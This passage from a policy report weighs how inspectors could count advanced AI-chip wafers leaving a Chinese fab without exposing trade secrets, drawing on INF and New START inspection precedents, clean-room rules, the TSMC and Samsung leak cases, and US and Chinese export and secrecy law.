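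Detailed rules at Votkinsk limited each X-ray image to the missile's second stage and a short margin at each end. Within that area, the image could include only two strips along the top and bottom edges, so inspectors saw the outline of the stage but not its middle. The finest detail they could make out was about 7 millimetres across. Soviet staff placed radiation detectors on the railcar to check where the beam had gone, and could shield the rest of the missile. If an image showed too much, the inspectors had to erase it while the Soviets watched, and try again.

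Something similar could work for wafers leaving a fab. An Ascend 950 compute die is about 20 millimetres across. A camera that could resolve nothing smaller than a millimetre would show the size of the dies on a wafer, but not the circuits, whose smallest features are more than ten thousand times finer. It could distinguish large accelerator dies from the smaller dies of most phone processors. The fab could supply the lens, to be sure that the camera captured no finer detail, and let the inspectors test it on a known pattern.

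A chip designer could get around this by splitting an accelerator into more, smaller dies, and the Ascend 950 already uses two. The INF negotiators had only a few types of missile to tell apart, and each type stayed in service for years. But SMIC's many customers keep bringing it new designs, so inspectors would need a more flexible rule than a fixed length.

### What can leave through a fab's gate

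At Votkinsk, any railcar shorter than 14 metres could leave without a search, because an SS-20 would not fit inside. A fab has no such size threshold, because a person can carry out a wafer carrier by hand or a single die in a pocket. Inspectors would have to check people, rubbish, laundry, and machine parts going out for repair. The fab's own guards presumably watch for theft already, but they would be working for the company under suspicion.

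Checking the declared shipments would be easy compared with making sure that nothing left by another route. At a yield of 20%, SMIC would need about 3,000 carriers of wafers, or roughly eight a day, to produce this year's estimated 2.1 million Ascend 950 dies. Even if SMIC's advanced lines ran at their full capacity, which SemiAnalysis puts at 60,000 wafers a month, only about 80 carriers a day would leave. A few inspectors with a suitable machine could check all of them.

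Dust would ruin the wafers if inspectors opened the carriers in an ordinary guardhouse, so a fab would need a small clean room at the exit. The INF Treaty set a modest precedent by requiring the host to provide an inspection building with controlled temperature and humidity.

Watching only the gate would protect SMIC's recipes, process flow and tool settings almost completely, and better than any arrangement that lets inspectors into the building, but it would not hide the size of each shipment. The INF rules are also a poor model for what inspectors may do with the information they gather. The treaty's inspection protocol, posted on the Federation of American Scientists website, let inspectors disclose what they learned only with permission from the government that sent them. This kept the information from the public, but an American inspector could tell the American government everything.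 SMIC would need a stricter rule, because it wants to keep its secrets from the American government most of all.

The treaty was also reciprocal. The United States opened the Magna plant largely so that each side would have inspectors at the other's gate. China would probably ask for the same, which could mean Chinese inspectors living outside a fab in Arizona.

### When the two sides disagreed about the X-ray machine

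The American X-ray system, CargoScan, was still not in use at the start of 1990. Soviet officials had raised concerns about how the Americans would store the images, how both sides would operate the machine and whether it was safe.

On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. The inspectors measured it and asked to X-ray it, but the Soviets said CargoScan was not ready. Both sides agreed to keep the railcar in a building in the American compound, under constant watch, while their governments talked. On 9 March the Soviets announced that they were taking the railcar away. The inspectors had the canister opened and looked inside. Two more railcars with missiles left that day without an X-ray, despite American objections.

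The American secretary of state lodged an official protest. Experts from both countries then spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes to the procedures, and CargoScan was working by the end of the month. According to this account, portal monitoring otherwise developed much as the negotiators had intended. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the American body that later handled such inspections, the monitoring lasted until 31 May 2001, when the treaty's inspection rights ended.

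The inspectors could always measure the railcars and ask to look inside a canister. A fab agreement should have a similar fallback for when the instruments fail or someone objects to them. The parties would also be wise to agree on the instruments before the treaty takes effect. CargoScan came into use about 22 months after the INF Treaty took effect. In that time, SMIC would ship about 5,500 carriers of Ascend 950 wafers at this year's estimated rate.

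### Counting warheads under covers

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, limited the number of deployed nuclear warheads. One missile can carry several warheads, each inside a reentry vehicle, a cone that protects it as it falls back through the atmosphere. Under the earlier START treaty, inspectors confirmed only that a missile carried no more warheads than the maximum for its type. New START's inspectors checked the number declared for the individual missile, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains. They therefore had to look under the missile's nose without learning the shape of the cones.

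NTI's *Annex on Inspection Activities* sets out the procedure. The inspectors chose a missile, and the host could take its front section to a separate room to prepare it out of sight. The inspectors first checked that the room held no other reentry vehicles, then watched or sealed the exits. The host put a soft, rigid or rigid-framed cover over each reentry vehicle. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to count the covered vehicles from a spot the escort chose, no more than five metres away.

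If the host said that an object on the missile was not a warhead, it had to demonstrate this, and could use a neutron detector. The escort measured the background radiation some distance away, added four times the square root of the count, and compared the result with a reading from the object. If the background was 400 counts, for example, the object passed with a reading of up to 480. The detector measured only objects that the host had declared were not warheads, so it produced no data about real warheads.

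The covers had caused trouble under START. In 2005 the United States held a demonstration to settle doubts about whether its Trident II missiles carried more warheads than they should, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of Trident II SLBMs* (2005). For the Russian SS-25, the two countries added measurements, visual checks and seals to confirm that the cover was in the agreed position, according to another Department of Defense document. New START let inspectors see the covers before the host put them on, and measure the rigid ones. A fab could let inspectors check its covers for screens and machines in the same way, so that they would know what could fit underneath.

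Wafers would be easier to count than warheads. They lie flat in a carrier, about a centimetre apart, so an inspector looking in from the front sees mostly their edges. The inspector could count 25 wafers without seeing any circuits, and the fab would not need to cover them.

The inspector would not know what was on the wafers, however. New START dealt with this problem by counting anything that looked like a warhead as one unless the host showed otherwise. A chip agreement could likewise count every wafer from an advanced line as an accelerator wafer until the fab proved otherwise. This might work on a line that made almost only accelerators. But SMIC's N+3 line also makes phone processors, which give off no radiation or other simple signal to distinguish them from accelerators, and each demonstration would risk exposing another product's design. The low-resolution camera might be good enough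 for many of these cases.

### Smaller rules that a fab could borrow

New START also offers a way to keep wafer carriers from being removed before inspectors arrive. The host had to stop removing missiles from a site, along with any container or closed vehicle large enough to hold one, within an hour of learning that the inspectors had chosen it. A fab could not stop moving all its wafers, because some spoil if they wait too long between steps, but it could keep carriers from leaving the building and log those that moved inside it. An hour is still long enough to take a few carriers out by hand, so SMIC might also need permanent cameras or seals on the exits.

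Each missile had a unique identifier, which the host applied with its own technology. Fabs commonly mark wafers with a code already, so they could easily adopt this practice. But a dishonest fab could put the same code on two wafers, and inspectors would notice only if they saw both. Duplicates were less of a worry with missiles, which are few, large and hard to move unseen.

The photography rules would suit a fab particularly well. Inspectors could not use their own cameras. If they had a question about an object or building, they agreed on the angle with the escort, who took the picture with the host's camera and printed copies for the inspection report. The inspectors could check that the print was sharp enough. In a fab, the escort could frame a picture of a disputed machine to keep its screen out of view, and the inspectors would see what the picture left out before they accepted it.

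## Clean rooms, the outsiders already admitted to them, and how secrets have leaked

New START's photography rules would help a fab keep its secrets, but a fab, unlike a missile base, would also have to protect its wafers from particles from inspectors' skin, hair and clothing. Fabs offer more direct evidence than missile bases do, because they routinely admit outsiders to repair machines and audit quality, and courts in Taiwan and South Korea have recently examined how chipmakers' secrets got out.

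### What the air in a clean room allows

Some features of an advanced chip are tens of nanometres wide, so a particle 100 nanometres across can ruin a die. The international clean-room standard, ISO 14644-1, grades rooms by how many particles a cubic metre of air may contain.

| Class | Limit for particles of 0.1 micrometres or more | Limit for particles of 0.5 micrometres or more |
|---|---|---|
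| ISO 3 | 1,000 | 35 |
| ISO 4 | 10,000 | 352 |
| ISO 5 | 100,000 | 3,520 |
| ISO 6 | 1,000,000 | 35,200 |

Ordinary indoor air usually has millions of the larger particles per cubic metre, and people constantly add more. Clean-room training courses often quote 100,000 particles a minute for someone sitting still in normal clothes and several million for someone walking. A full suit with hood, mask, gloves and boots holds back most of them, but estimates for a person moving around in one range from roughly ten thousand to a million a minute, depending on the suit and on which sizes the researchers count. A suited person who sheds 100,000 of the larger particles a minute would add enough each minute to bring 28 cubic metres of perfectly clean air up to the ISO 5 limit, or about 2,900 cubic metres up to the ISO 3 limit.

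Fabs limit contamination by blowing filtered air from the ceiling down through the floor and by keeping people and wafers apart. Hoists on ceiling rails move the wafers from machine to machine in sealed carriers. A carrier normally opens only after docking with a machine, where the air is much cleaner than in the aisles.

This makes inspection easier than the particle limits suggest. Four suited inspectors who stay in the aisles and touch nothing would add little to the contamination risk from the fab's own technicians. Dust is a poor reason to refuse entry, though a fab with something to hide could use it as an excuse. An agreement could hold inspectors to the same cleanliness rules as a machine supplier's visiting engineer, which would make it harder for SMIC to invent stricter ones.

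Those rules would still shape the visit. Inspectors would need training and time to put on the suits, and the team would have to be small. The fab would have to approve their instruments in advance, because some plastics give off vapours and some radios interfere with machines. Keeping the instruments at the fab between visits would be simplest. The fab would object to swabs for reasons of cleanliness as well as secrecy, since they can leave fibres or residue.

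Inspectors could not open a carrier in the aisle either, but they may be able to count its wafers without opening it. The docking port on a machine usually has a sensor that detects which of the carrier's slots hold wafers. After testing the sensor on a carrier with known contents, an inspector could pick another carrier, watch it dock and read the count.

Contamination can be very expensive. In January 2019, TSMC found that a bad batch of resist had spoiled wafers at a fab in Tainan, and estimated it would cut that quarter's revenue by about $550 million. In early 2022, contaminated materials disrupted two Japanese factories shared by Western Digital and Kioxia, and Western Digital put the loss at 6.5 exabytes of flash memory or more. Both incidents were caused by materials, not visitors. Bad materials can reach thousands of wafers, whereas a careless inspector would probably ruin at most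 one carrier of 25. At roughly $10,000 for a 7-nanometre-class wafer, the loss would be $250,000 and up to three months of processing. An inspection agreement should specify who pays for such damage.

Inspectors could do more damage with their electronics than with the skin they shed, so they should not expect to plug anything in. LaPedus (2020), in *Industry Pushes For Fab Tool Security Standards*, describes how a virus got into TSMC's fabs in 2018 through a mistake in installing software for a new machine, and spread once the machine was on the network. A single machine can contain eight computers, some with operating systems too old to update.

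### Windows, cameras and watching from a distance

Many fabs have a corridor with windows onto the production floor. An inspector there needs no clean-room suit and sheds no particles on the wafers. They could recognise many machines by their shape and count those near the glass, which would give a rough idea of capacity and reveal some suppliers. They would learn no recipes unless a screen faced the window. But the host knows what is visible from the corridor, so anyone hiding wafers would keep them elsewhere.

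Cameras that could read the labels on carriers across the whole fab floor would record which machines each carrier visited and for how long, which is most of the process flow. Cameras that covered only the exits and the racks where finished wafers wait would reveal far less. They would also be more useful for detecting the removal of wafers, the main thing inspectors can't otherwise see.

In a remote inspection, an escort would carry a camera while inspectors watched from another city or country. Chipmakers already do some technical work this way. LaPedus cites figures from the trade association SEMI showing that their use of remote diagnosis software more than doubled between February and April 2020, early in the pandemic. Remote inspection would avoid dust and most of the travel. But the fab would not control the room where the inspectors watched, so they could photograph anything on the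 screen.

LaPedus quotes Aki Fujimura, head of the chip software company D2S, as saying that many fabs and mask shops (which make reticles) already ban phones, although this makes it harder to consult experts about a faulty machine. He also said that in many cases the machines' network has no physical connection to any computer that can reach the outside world. A live video feed would need an exception to that kind of rule.

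### The outsiders who already go in

TSMC has said that a large chipmaker might have 1,500 machines from 75 suppliers. The suppliers' engineers install many of these machines and come back to repair them. Customers send auditors, particularly carmakers and others who need very reliable chips. In the United States, a small number of fabs also admit assessors who check whether they can be trusted with military work. (Governments sometimes send officials to check how a buyer is using exported equipment, too.)

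| Outsider | What they usually see | What binds them |
|---|---|---|
| Machine supplier's engineer | The supplier's own machine, often with its settings and logs, and whatever stands nearby | A confidentiality contract, the fab's security rules and the hope of further sales |
| Customer's quality auditor | Procedures, and quality records for the customer's own products | A confidentiality contract |
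| Assessor of American defence suppliers | Who may enter, who has security clearance and how staff handle designs | Government secrecy rules and criminal law |

The suppliers' engineers are the best precedent for inspectors, because they work next to live recipes. SMIC could hardly argue that no outsider may ever stand beside its machines, since many came from foreign companies whose engineers had to install them. LaPedus reports that each chipmaker sets its own security rules for suppliers, and that many ban USB sticks.

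In a fab with 1,500 machines and 75 suppliers, each supplier knows an average of 20 machines, so no supplier's engineer learns much about the rest of the process. But an inspector looking for undeclared machines would walk past all 1,500, seeing less of each machine but more of the whole line, including the order of the machines and where most of them are.

Inspectors also lack the commercial incentive that suppliers have to protect a fab's secrets, since a supplier whose engineer leaks can lose a customer worth billions of dollars. A customer's auditors differ from inspectors too, because their employer wants the fab to do well and is asking about its own chips. Huawei's auditors presumably learn a good deal about the Ascend 950 line, but we can't infer much from that about what SMIC would show someone acting for the United States.

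### Trusting cleared people or trusting the fab's data

The American defence programme began in 2004. A Pentagon agency runs its accreditation, which is meant to keep military designs from leaking or being altered. According to *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), a paper from the defence industry association NDIA, the Pentagon requires accredited suppliers for chips designed specifically for military use in its more important systems. An accredited fab must follow either export-control rules or the rules for information classified as secret. The second essentially requires clearance for the whole facility, which rules out most foreign fabs. The paper also describes requirements that discourage American fabs.

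Trusted Foundry assessors check little beyond whether the fab can keep secrets, so they and the fab want much the same thing. *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023) reports the conclusions of 27 experts whom the US Air Force's chief scientist brought together. They found that the programme assumes, without verifying, that ordinary commercial practice keeps chips free of tampering. At the time, the most advanced accredited process was 12 nanometres. The panel thought that controls based on security-cleared staff would be costly and add little at leading-edge fabs, where automated systems do most of the work.

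The Pentagon has therefore been developing a second approach, called quantifiable assurance, although the panel pointed out that assurance can't be quantified. The approach uses data that fabs already collect for quality control. An unexplained delay between two steps, for example, might mean that someone took the wafers aside to tamper with them. Other checks are meant to detect a batch that was treated differently from the rest, or extra chips that the fab made from a customer's design without permission.

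That last check is very close to what a chip agreement needs. A pilot project tested the approach with two design teams, three chips and two fabs, and both fabs handed over the data the government asked for. Most of the data already existed, but people had to compile it by hand and the formats varied widely. The assessment of the manufacturing data was still in progress when the panel reported, so the pilot mainly showed that fabs can supply such data and didn't establish that the data would expose cheating.

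Sharing proprietary data was also "a major barrier" in the pilot, even though it was between American authorities and fabs that had agreed to take part. The panel doubted that the method would work on a larger scale without a new way to share such data. In a related project for military GPS chips, the companies had to give the government all their design information, but the files arrived with important pieces missing because of confidentiality agreements with third parties. SMIC could have the same difficulty with its toolmakers and customers even if it wanted to cooperate.

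The data would be harder to trust under a treaty, because the fab itself would be the suspect. The panel rated reticle making and wafer processing as the least vulnerable stages in a chip's life, since an adversary would find it extremely hard to change anything there undetected. That reassures a fab looking for tampering, but it would not help if SMIC's managers had ordered the extra wafers themselves.

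The fab could at least make its records hard to change later. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026) describes a proposal by Prabhu Jayanna of the chip designer AMD, in which every major manufacturing step leaves a permanent record that independent auditors can review. Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* suggests a narrower measure, in which TSMC would keep its list of chip identifiers private but publish a hash of it, so that anyone checking the list later could tell if someone had altered it. Publishing the hash would cost almost nothing and disclose very little about the list. But the hash can't show whether the original list was complete, so inspectors would still have to compare the list with wafers on the factory floor.

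Inspectors would also have to be careful about which records they asked for. Every carrier of the same product follows much the same route, so the full history of even one randomly chosen carrier would reveal the process flow for the whole product. It would be much safer to ask only for the date each carrier entered the line, the date it left and the number of wafers in it, which would be enough for a count.

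### How TSMC's 2-nanometre secrets got out

The best-documented recent theft involved a machine supplier. Chen Li-ming worked in the yield department of a TSMC fab, then left for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that makes etching machines. According to prosecutors, Chen repeatedly asked two TSMC engineers for trade secrets between 2023 and 2025. The aim was to help Tokyo Electron improve its etching machines so that TSMC would approve them for mass production of 2-nanometre chips (謝, 2026, *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞*, Central News Agency, Taiwan).

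The secrets leaked through remote access to TSMC's systems, not through the clean room. According to the Chinese technology news report *台积电泄密案新进展：主犯工程师被判刑10年* (快科技, 2026), Chen met former colleagues in restaurants and private homes, where they logged in remotely and Chen photographed the screen with a phone. The report gives a total of more than ten documents, while Cankaya writes that investigators found over 1,000 images. These figures could both be right if the documents were long.

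Prosecutors later found more TSMC secrets on a Tokyo Electron hard drive, and charged Chen Li-ming and a third TSMC engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, over those as well. Taiwan's Supreme Court made the longest sentences final on 30 July 2026. Chen Li-ming got ten years and Chen Wei-chieh got six. The two engineers who had helped with the 2-nanometre material got three years and two years, and did not appeal. Tokyo Electron received a suspended penalty and has to pay TSMC NT$100 million and the state NT$50 million. One of its employees, who had deleted some of the photographs, got a suspended ten-month sentence and was still appealing at the end of July.

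TSMC kept buying from Tokyo Electron. In June, TSMC's chairman told shareholders that the two companies still had a good supply relationship, as DIGITIMES's *日本熊本二廠2028年投產目標不變 魏哲家強調TEL仍是台積電優秀供應商* (2026) reports. The risk of losing a customer may therefore deter suppliers less than expected, because TSMC needs Tokyo Electron's machines too.

The case is a good argument against inspecting a fab over a video link, because a fab can ban phones on its own floor but can't enforce the ban in a restaurant. If inspectors need live video, they could watch it in a room at the fab's gate, where guards can take their phones away. This would keep them out of the clean room but wouldn't save them the journey.

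### Samsung's recipe plan in a notebook

The thieves in the Samsung case didn't need a camera to copy the company's process for 18-nanometre DRAM, the main working memory in computers. The process had cost 1.6 trillion won (roughly a billion dollars) to develop, and it went to CXMT, a Chinese memory maker founded in 2016. The central document was a "process recipe plan", which sets out the machines, the order of the steps and the conditions for making the chip.

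Investigators found that in September 2016 a Samsung engineer surnamed Park copied process information by hand onto 12 pages of a notebook, then left to join CXMT, according to 채 (2026), *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*, which cites the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo. VnExpress' *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China* puts the number of process steps at about 600. The engineer reportedly expected Samsung to notice copied files or photographs, and wrote in a company notebook to look less suspicious.

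CXMT also hired former Samsung staff for at least twice their old pay. According to prosecutors' documents described in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*, CXMT had planned dates for getting the recipe plan, hiring key engineers and starting production. It hoped to make 10,000 wafers a month from August 2018. 채 dates its mass production of 18-nanometre DRAM to 2023, so even with the recipe and dozens of people who knew how Samsung worked, CXMT seems to have needed several years longer than planned.

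The outcomes are still unsettled:

- Jeon, who had worked at Samsung for 28 years and handled equipment investment at CXMT, got seven years in April 2026. An appeal court cut this to five on 22 October, partly because Jeon had testified in related cases. Both sides then had a week to appeal, according to 이 (2026), in *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고*.
- Kim, CXMT's first head of development, got six years and a fine on appeal. The Supreme Court sent the case back in February 2026 because the lower court had not ruled separately on obtaining, using and passing on the secrets.
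- Park is hiding in China and is the subject of an Interpol notice.
- Most of the other defendants say they didn't know that anyone had stolen the plan.

Smaller cases also involve insiders. In August 2026, a South Korean court upheld an 18-month sentence for a former employee of the memory maker SK Hynix who had leaked image-sensor secrets while looking for work with Chinese companies (Wang 2026, *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets*). In July, Taiwanese prosecutors accused a former TSMC deputy manager of copying 21 confidential documents (James 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*). The former manager had not been convicted when James's report appeared.

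### Could an escorted inspector have done the same?

An inspector almost certainly could not have carried out the TSMC theft, which needed an employee's login, a phone and meetings away from the site. An inspector who had no account on the fab's computers and left their phone at the gate would have no way to photograph hundreds of screens, and an escort would notice if they tried.

The notebook is more worrying, because inspectors normally take notes. Six hundred steps would fill 12 pages at 50 lines a page. At 30 seconds a line, copying them would take five hours, and a chemical inspection at a Schedule 2 plant can last 96 hours. An escort at the same table would probably notice, but never showing inspectors the recipe plan would be safer, even though OPCW inspectors commonly ask for the chemical equivalent. The fab could also supply the notebooks, which have to be made of special low-dust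 paper anyway, and have an escort read each page before it leaves the building.

None of this would stop inspectors from remembering what they see, but unlike a camera, a person's memory depends partly on understanding. In a 1973 experiment, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds. A master could replace about 16 of the pieces from memory, while a beginner managed about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the beginner. An inspector with no training in chip making would probably remember much less of an etching screen than a process engineer would.

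The Samsung case offers some evidence of how much of a process experts can rebuild from memory, but it comes from defendants with a lot to lose. Most of them say that former Samsung engineers pooled their memories to develop CXMT's process. Jeon said at the first trial that engineers could rebuild the recipe plan that way, then said on appeal that it was impossible. The change came with an apology and a lighter sentence, so it deserves some suspicion.

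The numbers fit the later version better. Prosecutors told the court that CXMT's first plan had 536 steps, and that it grew to 615 after one expert arrived from Korea. 이 describes the expert as a specialist in ion implantation, and 채 credits the 615-step version to Park, so the expert may be Park. Jeon also testified that the first plan was poor, and that the order of the steps hardly changed once the new plan was ready. If people who had worked on DRAM at Samsung for years could not reconstruct the process from memory, an inspector could not do it after a few escorted walks.

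That helps protect the process flow as a whole, but a rival may need only a small part of it. SMIC's competitors have capable engineers who are stuck on particular problems, and it could be enough for an inspector to remember which gas SMIC uses for one difficult etch, or that SMIC gave up on a certain approach. SemiAnalysis gives the example of Karl-Heinz Kuesters, a former head of DRAM development at the German company Qimonda, who could advise CXMT on which parts of Qimonda's design were worth keeping. An inspector would know far less than Kuesters, but might be able to answer a few such questions.

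A camera also leaves evidence, and it was photographs, not the notebook, that exposed the Samsung leak. In 2022, investigators looking into a different theft searched a server and found a presentation full of photographs of Samsung's recipe plan. Park reportedly complained afterwards that Kim had taken pictures despite being told not to. Without those photographs the leak might never have been discovered, and even with them it took about six years. An inspector who remembered one setting and mentioned it to a future employer would leave nothing on any server. By the time anyone became suspicious, a five-year secrecy agreement like the one OPCW staff sign might have expired.

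## Export controls, secrecy laws and government visits to fabs

An inspector could break the law without leaking anything to a competitor. Under American export rules, showing certain technology to a foreigner may count as exporting it, and Americans need a licence for some kinds of work in advanced Chinese fabs. Chinese law limits what SMIC's staff may tell foreigners. The two governments could therefore agree to inspections that their own laws partly forbid.

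### When looking at a machine counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the American rules, the Export Administration Regulations. Under its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, technology is released through "visual or other inspection by a foreign person of items that reveals" it. Conversations and documents can release it too. If the release happens inside the United States, the rules call it a "deemed export" and treat the technology as sent to whichever country most recently made that person a citizen or permanent resident. A release abroad to someone from a third country is a "deemed reexport".

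Chip companies have to consider deemed exports whenever they show visitors around. A briefing by the ESD Alliance (2026), which represents makers of chip-design software, lists facility tours with visual inspections as one way to make a deemed export.

If a Chinese inspector read the settings on an etching machine at a fab in Arizona, the fab could be exporting technology to China. If a Brazilian inspector learned controlled technology from an American machine at SMIC's fab in Shanghai, that could be a reexport to Brazil. SMIC would least like to admit an American inspector, but an American would not cause this problem because the US rule concerns only foreigners.

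The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) explains that the rule applies only if an inspection actually reveals technology, meaning information needed to develop, make, use or repair an item. A brief look at a machine isn't necessarily enough, and neither is a chance to see something that the visitor never sees. A process recipe could easily qualify as technology, but the number of wafers in a carrier probably would not.

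A cover over a screen therefore protects the fab's secrets and prevents an unlicensed export, but it also gives SMIC a plausible excuse to refuse an inspector's request. If a Brazilian inspector asked an escort to lift the cover on an American machine, the escort could reply that American law forbids it, and the inspector would need legal advice to check whether that was true.

The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts deemed exports from a "regional stability" control that is one of its main licence requirements for sending advanced chip-making machines, and the related software and technology, to China. According to official guidance from 2022, discussed in the National Law Review, anti-terrorism controls have no such exemption. The same technology can be subject to several controls, so a deemed export that is exempt from one may still need a licence under another.

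### Americans working inside a Chinese fab

A separate rule, *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, restricts what Americans can do (online Code of Federal Regulations, eCFR, August 2026 text). They need a licence to ship equipment to a Chinese-owned fab that makes advanced chips, to help someone else ship it, or to service it there, if they know that the fab will use it to develop or make chips. This applies even to foreign equipment that the export rules would otherwise not cover. BIS normally presumes that it will refuse the licence.

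An American who only counted wafers would probably not need a license. The licensing rule excludes clerical work and anything not directly related to supplying or servicing specific items for advanced chip production. Certifying that finished chips have a security module shouldn't require a license either, because it concerns what comes out of the fab.

The risk begins when the inspector's work helps the fab. If an American inspector recalibrates a sensor that miscounts wafers at a machine's docking port, that could count as servicing a production machine. The machine locks that Aarne and Petrie propose would be riskier still. Fitting one could count as installation, and an American at the international body who approved a delivery of new reticles to SMIC might count as authorising a shipment.

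The exemptions fit a treaty inspectorate badly. Americans are exempt if they work for a company with its headquarters in the United States or certain friendly countries, unless a Chinese company owns a majority of it. An international organisation may not count as a company, so an American from a private auditing firm could perhaps recalibrate the sensor when an American from the inspectorate could not. US government employees on official business are exempt from some of the restrictions, but not from the one on advanced fabs. American law enforcement and intelligence operations are exempt from that one too, but an inspector is unlikely to want to give SMIC this as the legal basis for the visit.

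Packaging and testing are also outside the restriction on advanced fabs, as long as they don't change the chip's technology level. American inspectors could therefore do hands-on work at a packaging plant with much less legal risk, which is another reason to check features on finished chips.

A broader rule covers customers linked to military intelligence. Americans need a licence for any service, which could include advice, that they know may benefit such a customer. If the United States decided that SMIC was one, an American might need a licence even to suggest a better way to keep wafer records.

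### The permission an agreement would need

The United States has already solved part of this problem for chemical inspectors. Under eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, foreign OPCW inspectors may look at American equipment and discuss controlled technology without an individual licence. The exemption covers what they learn at the site, provided that business secrets are strictly protected, but not samples collected in the United States.

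The paragraph for nuclear inspectors would be a weaker model, because it covers the equipment and software they use but doesn't mention technology they see at a plant.

BIS did not change its rules to allow these releases under the Chemical Weapons Convention until May 1999 (Federal Register, 1999), about two years after the Convention took effect. A chip agreement would need its exemption in place before the first visit.

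Copying the exemption would not be enough for American inspectors, because exemptions of this kind don't apply to the rule on working in advanced Chinese fabs. BIS would have to amend that rule or issue licences.

| What happens | Legal problem | What would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign inspector learns controlled technology from an American machine | Deemed export or reexport | An exemption like the one for chemical inspectors |
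| An American inspector installs or repairs production equipment at SMIC | The rule on Americans' activities | An amendment to the rule, or a licence |
| Inspectors leave an American-made instrument in SMIC's care | SMIC is on the Entity List | A licence, or a new exemption |

The Entity List names organisations that the United States considers a security risk. Sending them almost any American item, even an ordinary consumer product, requires a licence, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*. An American camera left at a listed fab between visits to keep it clean could therefore require a licence. Storing it in a locked cabinet under the inspectorate's control might avoid this, but that would have to be settled beforehand.

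Individual licences would be too slow for inspections. In a survey reported in the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), 66% of companies had waited at least three months for an export licence, and 31% had waited one to two years. The council's members want faster licensing, so they have a reason to stress the delays. But even in three months, SMIC could process an undeclared batch of wafers from start to finish while the inspector waited for permission to travel.

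### What Chinese law would require

An American licence would not exempt anyone from Chinese law. At least four Chinese laws could affect an inspection, and most of them predate serious discussion of inspecting fabs.

China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, covers economic and scientific matters as well as military ones. A company's recipe isn't automatically a state secret, but officials can decide doubtful cases. The government's plan for dividing advanced capacity among chip designers seems more likely to be one, and a list of wafer shipments would partly reveal it. The revised law also protects "work secrets", a looser category of official information whose disclosure would do harm.

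Under the Data Security Law of 2021, a Chinese company may not give data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency, such as BIS, without official approval. An international inspectorate might not count as a law enforcement agency, but a company may still need a government security assessment to send "important data" abroad. Inspectors could avoid some of these restrictions by reading the wafer count on a screen at the fab and taking away only the total.

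China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers controlled technology that Chinese companies provide to foreigners, so showing an inspector a Chinese-made etching machine could raise much the same question as showing an American one. The inspector's nationality could matter too. A Japanese inspector might face more questions than a Brazilian one because, according to Zhong Lun's *China’s Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026* (2026), in January China banned or restricted exports to Japan of items with military uses if they might strengthen Japan's armed forces.

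China also has a list of restricted organisations. CIRS Group's *Dual-Use Exports to the US Further Restricted* (2026) reports that China added ten American organisations to it in June. An inspectorate would have to make sure that none of its contractors were on the list.

The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, the most awkward of the four, forbids organisations and individuals to help carry out foreign sanctions that China considers discriminatory. The government can refuse visas to people who took part in such sanctions, even indirectly, and freeze their assets. If an inspector's report led to American sanctions on a Chinese toolmaker, the law might be used against both the inspector and the SMIC employee who had answered questions about the tool.

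None of this would stop an inspection that the Chinese government wanted, because officials could grant the approvals. The Data Security Law also provides for requests made under treaties. The legal risk would fall on SMIC's staff, because a treaty would normally give immunity to the inspectors but not to the engineers accompanying them. An engineer who isn't sure what the law allows will say as little as possible, which will look like obstruction to the inspectors.

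China could reduce the problem by listing in its own law the facts that fab staff may disclose, and using the same list in the facility agreement. An engineer could then answer a question about the number of carriers without first consulting a lawyer.

### The tools on the factory floor

Even small supplies in SMIC's fab could interest American investigators. Kharon reports that BIS took action against Coastal, a Californian company, over unlicensed sales of polyvinyl alcohol brushes to two SMIC subsidiaries. Coastal sold some of the brushes through distributors, and a senior executive said the company hadn't known it needed a licence. An inspector who noticed the brand name on a box of brushes could prompt a similar case without learning anything about SMIC's recipes.

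American officials would learn more from the machines. They presumably know about most of the equipment that SMIC bought directly from large foreign suppliers, but probably know less about machines that reached SMIC through intermediaries, and about which Chinese machines now work well enough for mass production. With a full list of the machines, the United States could press a foreign supplier to stop providing spare parts, or restrict the foreign components that a promising Chinese toolmaker still needs.

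SMIC would have little reason to believe a US promise not to use inspection findings for sanctions. If the United States put a Chinese toolmaker on the Entity List six months after a visit, SMIC could not tell whether the information came from an inspector, a customs record or a spy. US officials need "specific and articulable facts" to add an organisation to the list, but they would not have to tell SMIC where they got them.

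An honest official could also break the promise by accident, because someone who has read that a Chinese etching machine depends on a particular German pump can't forget it when drafting the next export controls.

American policy also changes quickly. In 2025, BIS extended its restrictions to companies owned by those on its lists. Less than two months later, it suspended the change until 10 November 2026 because of trade talks with China, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026). SMIC could reasonably expect an American promise to hold only until the next negotiation.

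Keeping the findings from the American government would be safer. Inspectors from other countries could record the number of machines of each type but not their makers. Covering the nameplates would help a little, though an experienced engineer can recognise a lithography machine by its shape.

The United States could also authorise spare parts and repairs in advance for every machine that SMIC declared by a certain date. This would give SMIC a legal document to rely on, although the United States could revoke it. The United States would also give up some of the pressure that its export controls are meant to create.

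China would protect itself mainly by threatening to end the inspections if sanctions followed. But the United States adds Chinese companies to its sanctions lists fairly often, so sooner or later an addition unrelated to any inspection would look like a broken promise.

### American end-use checks in China

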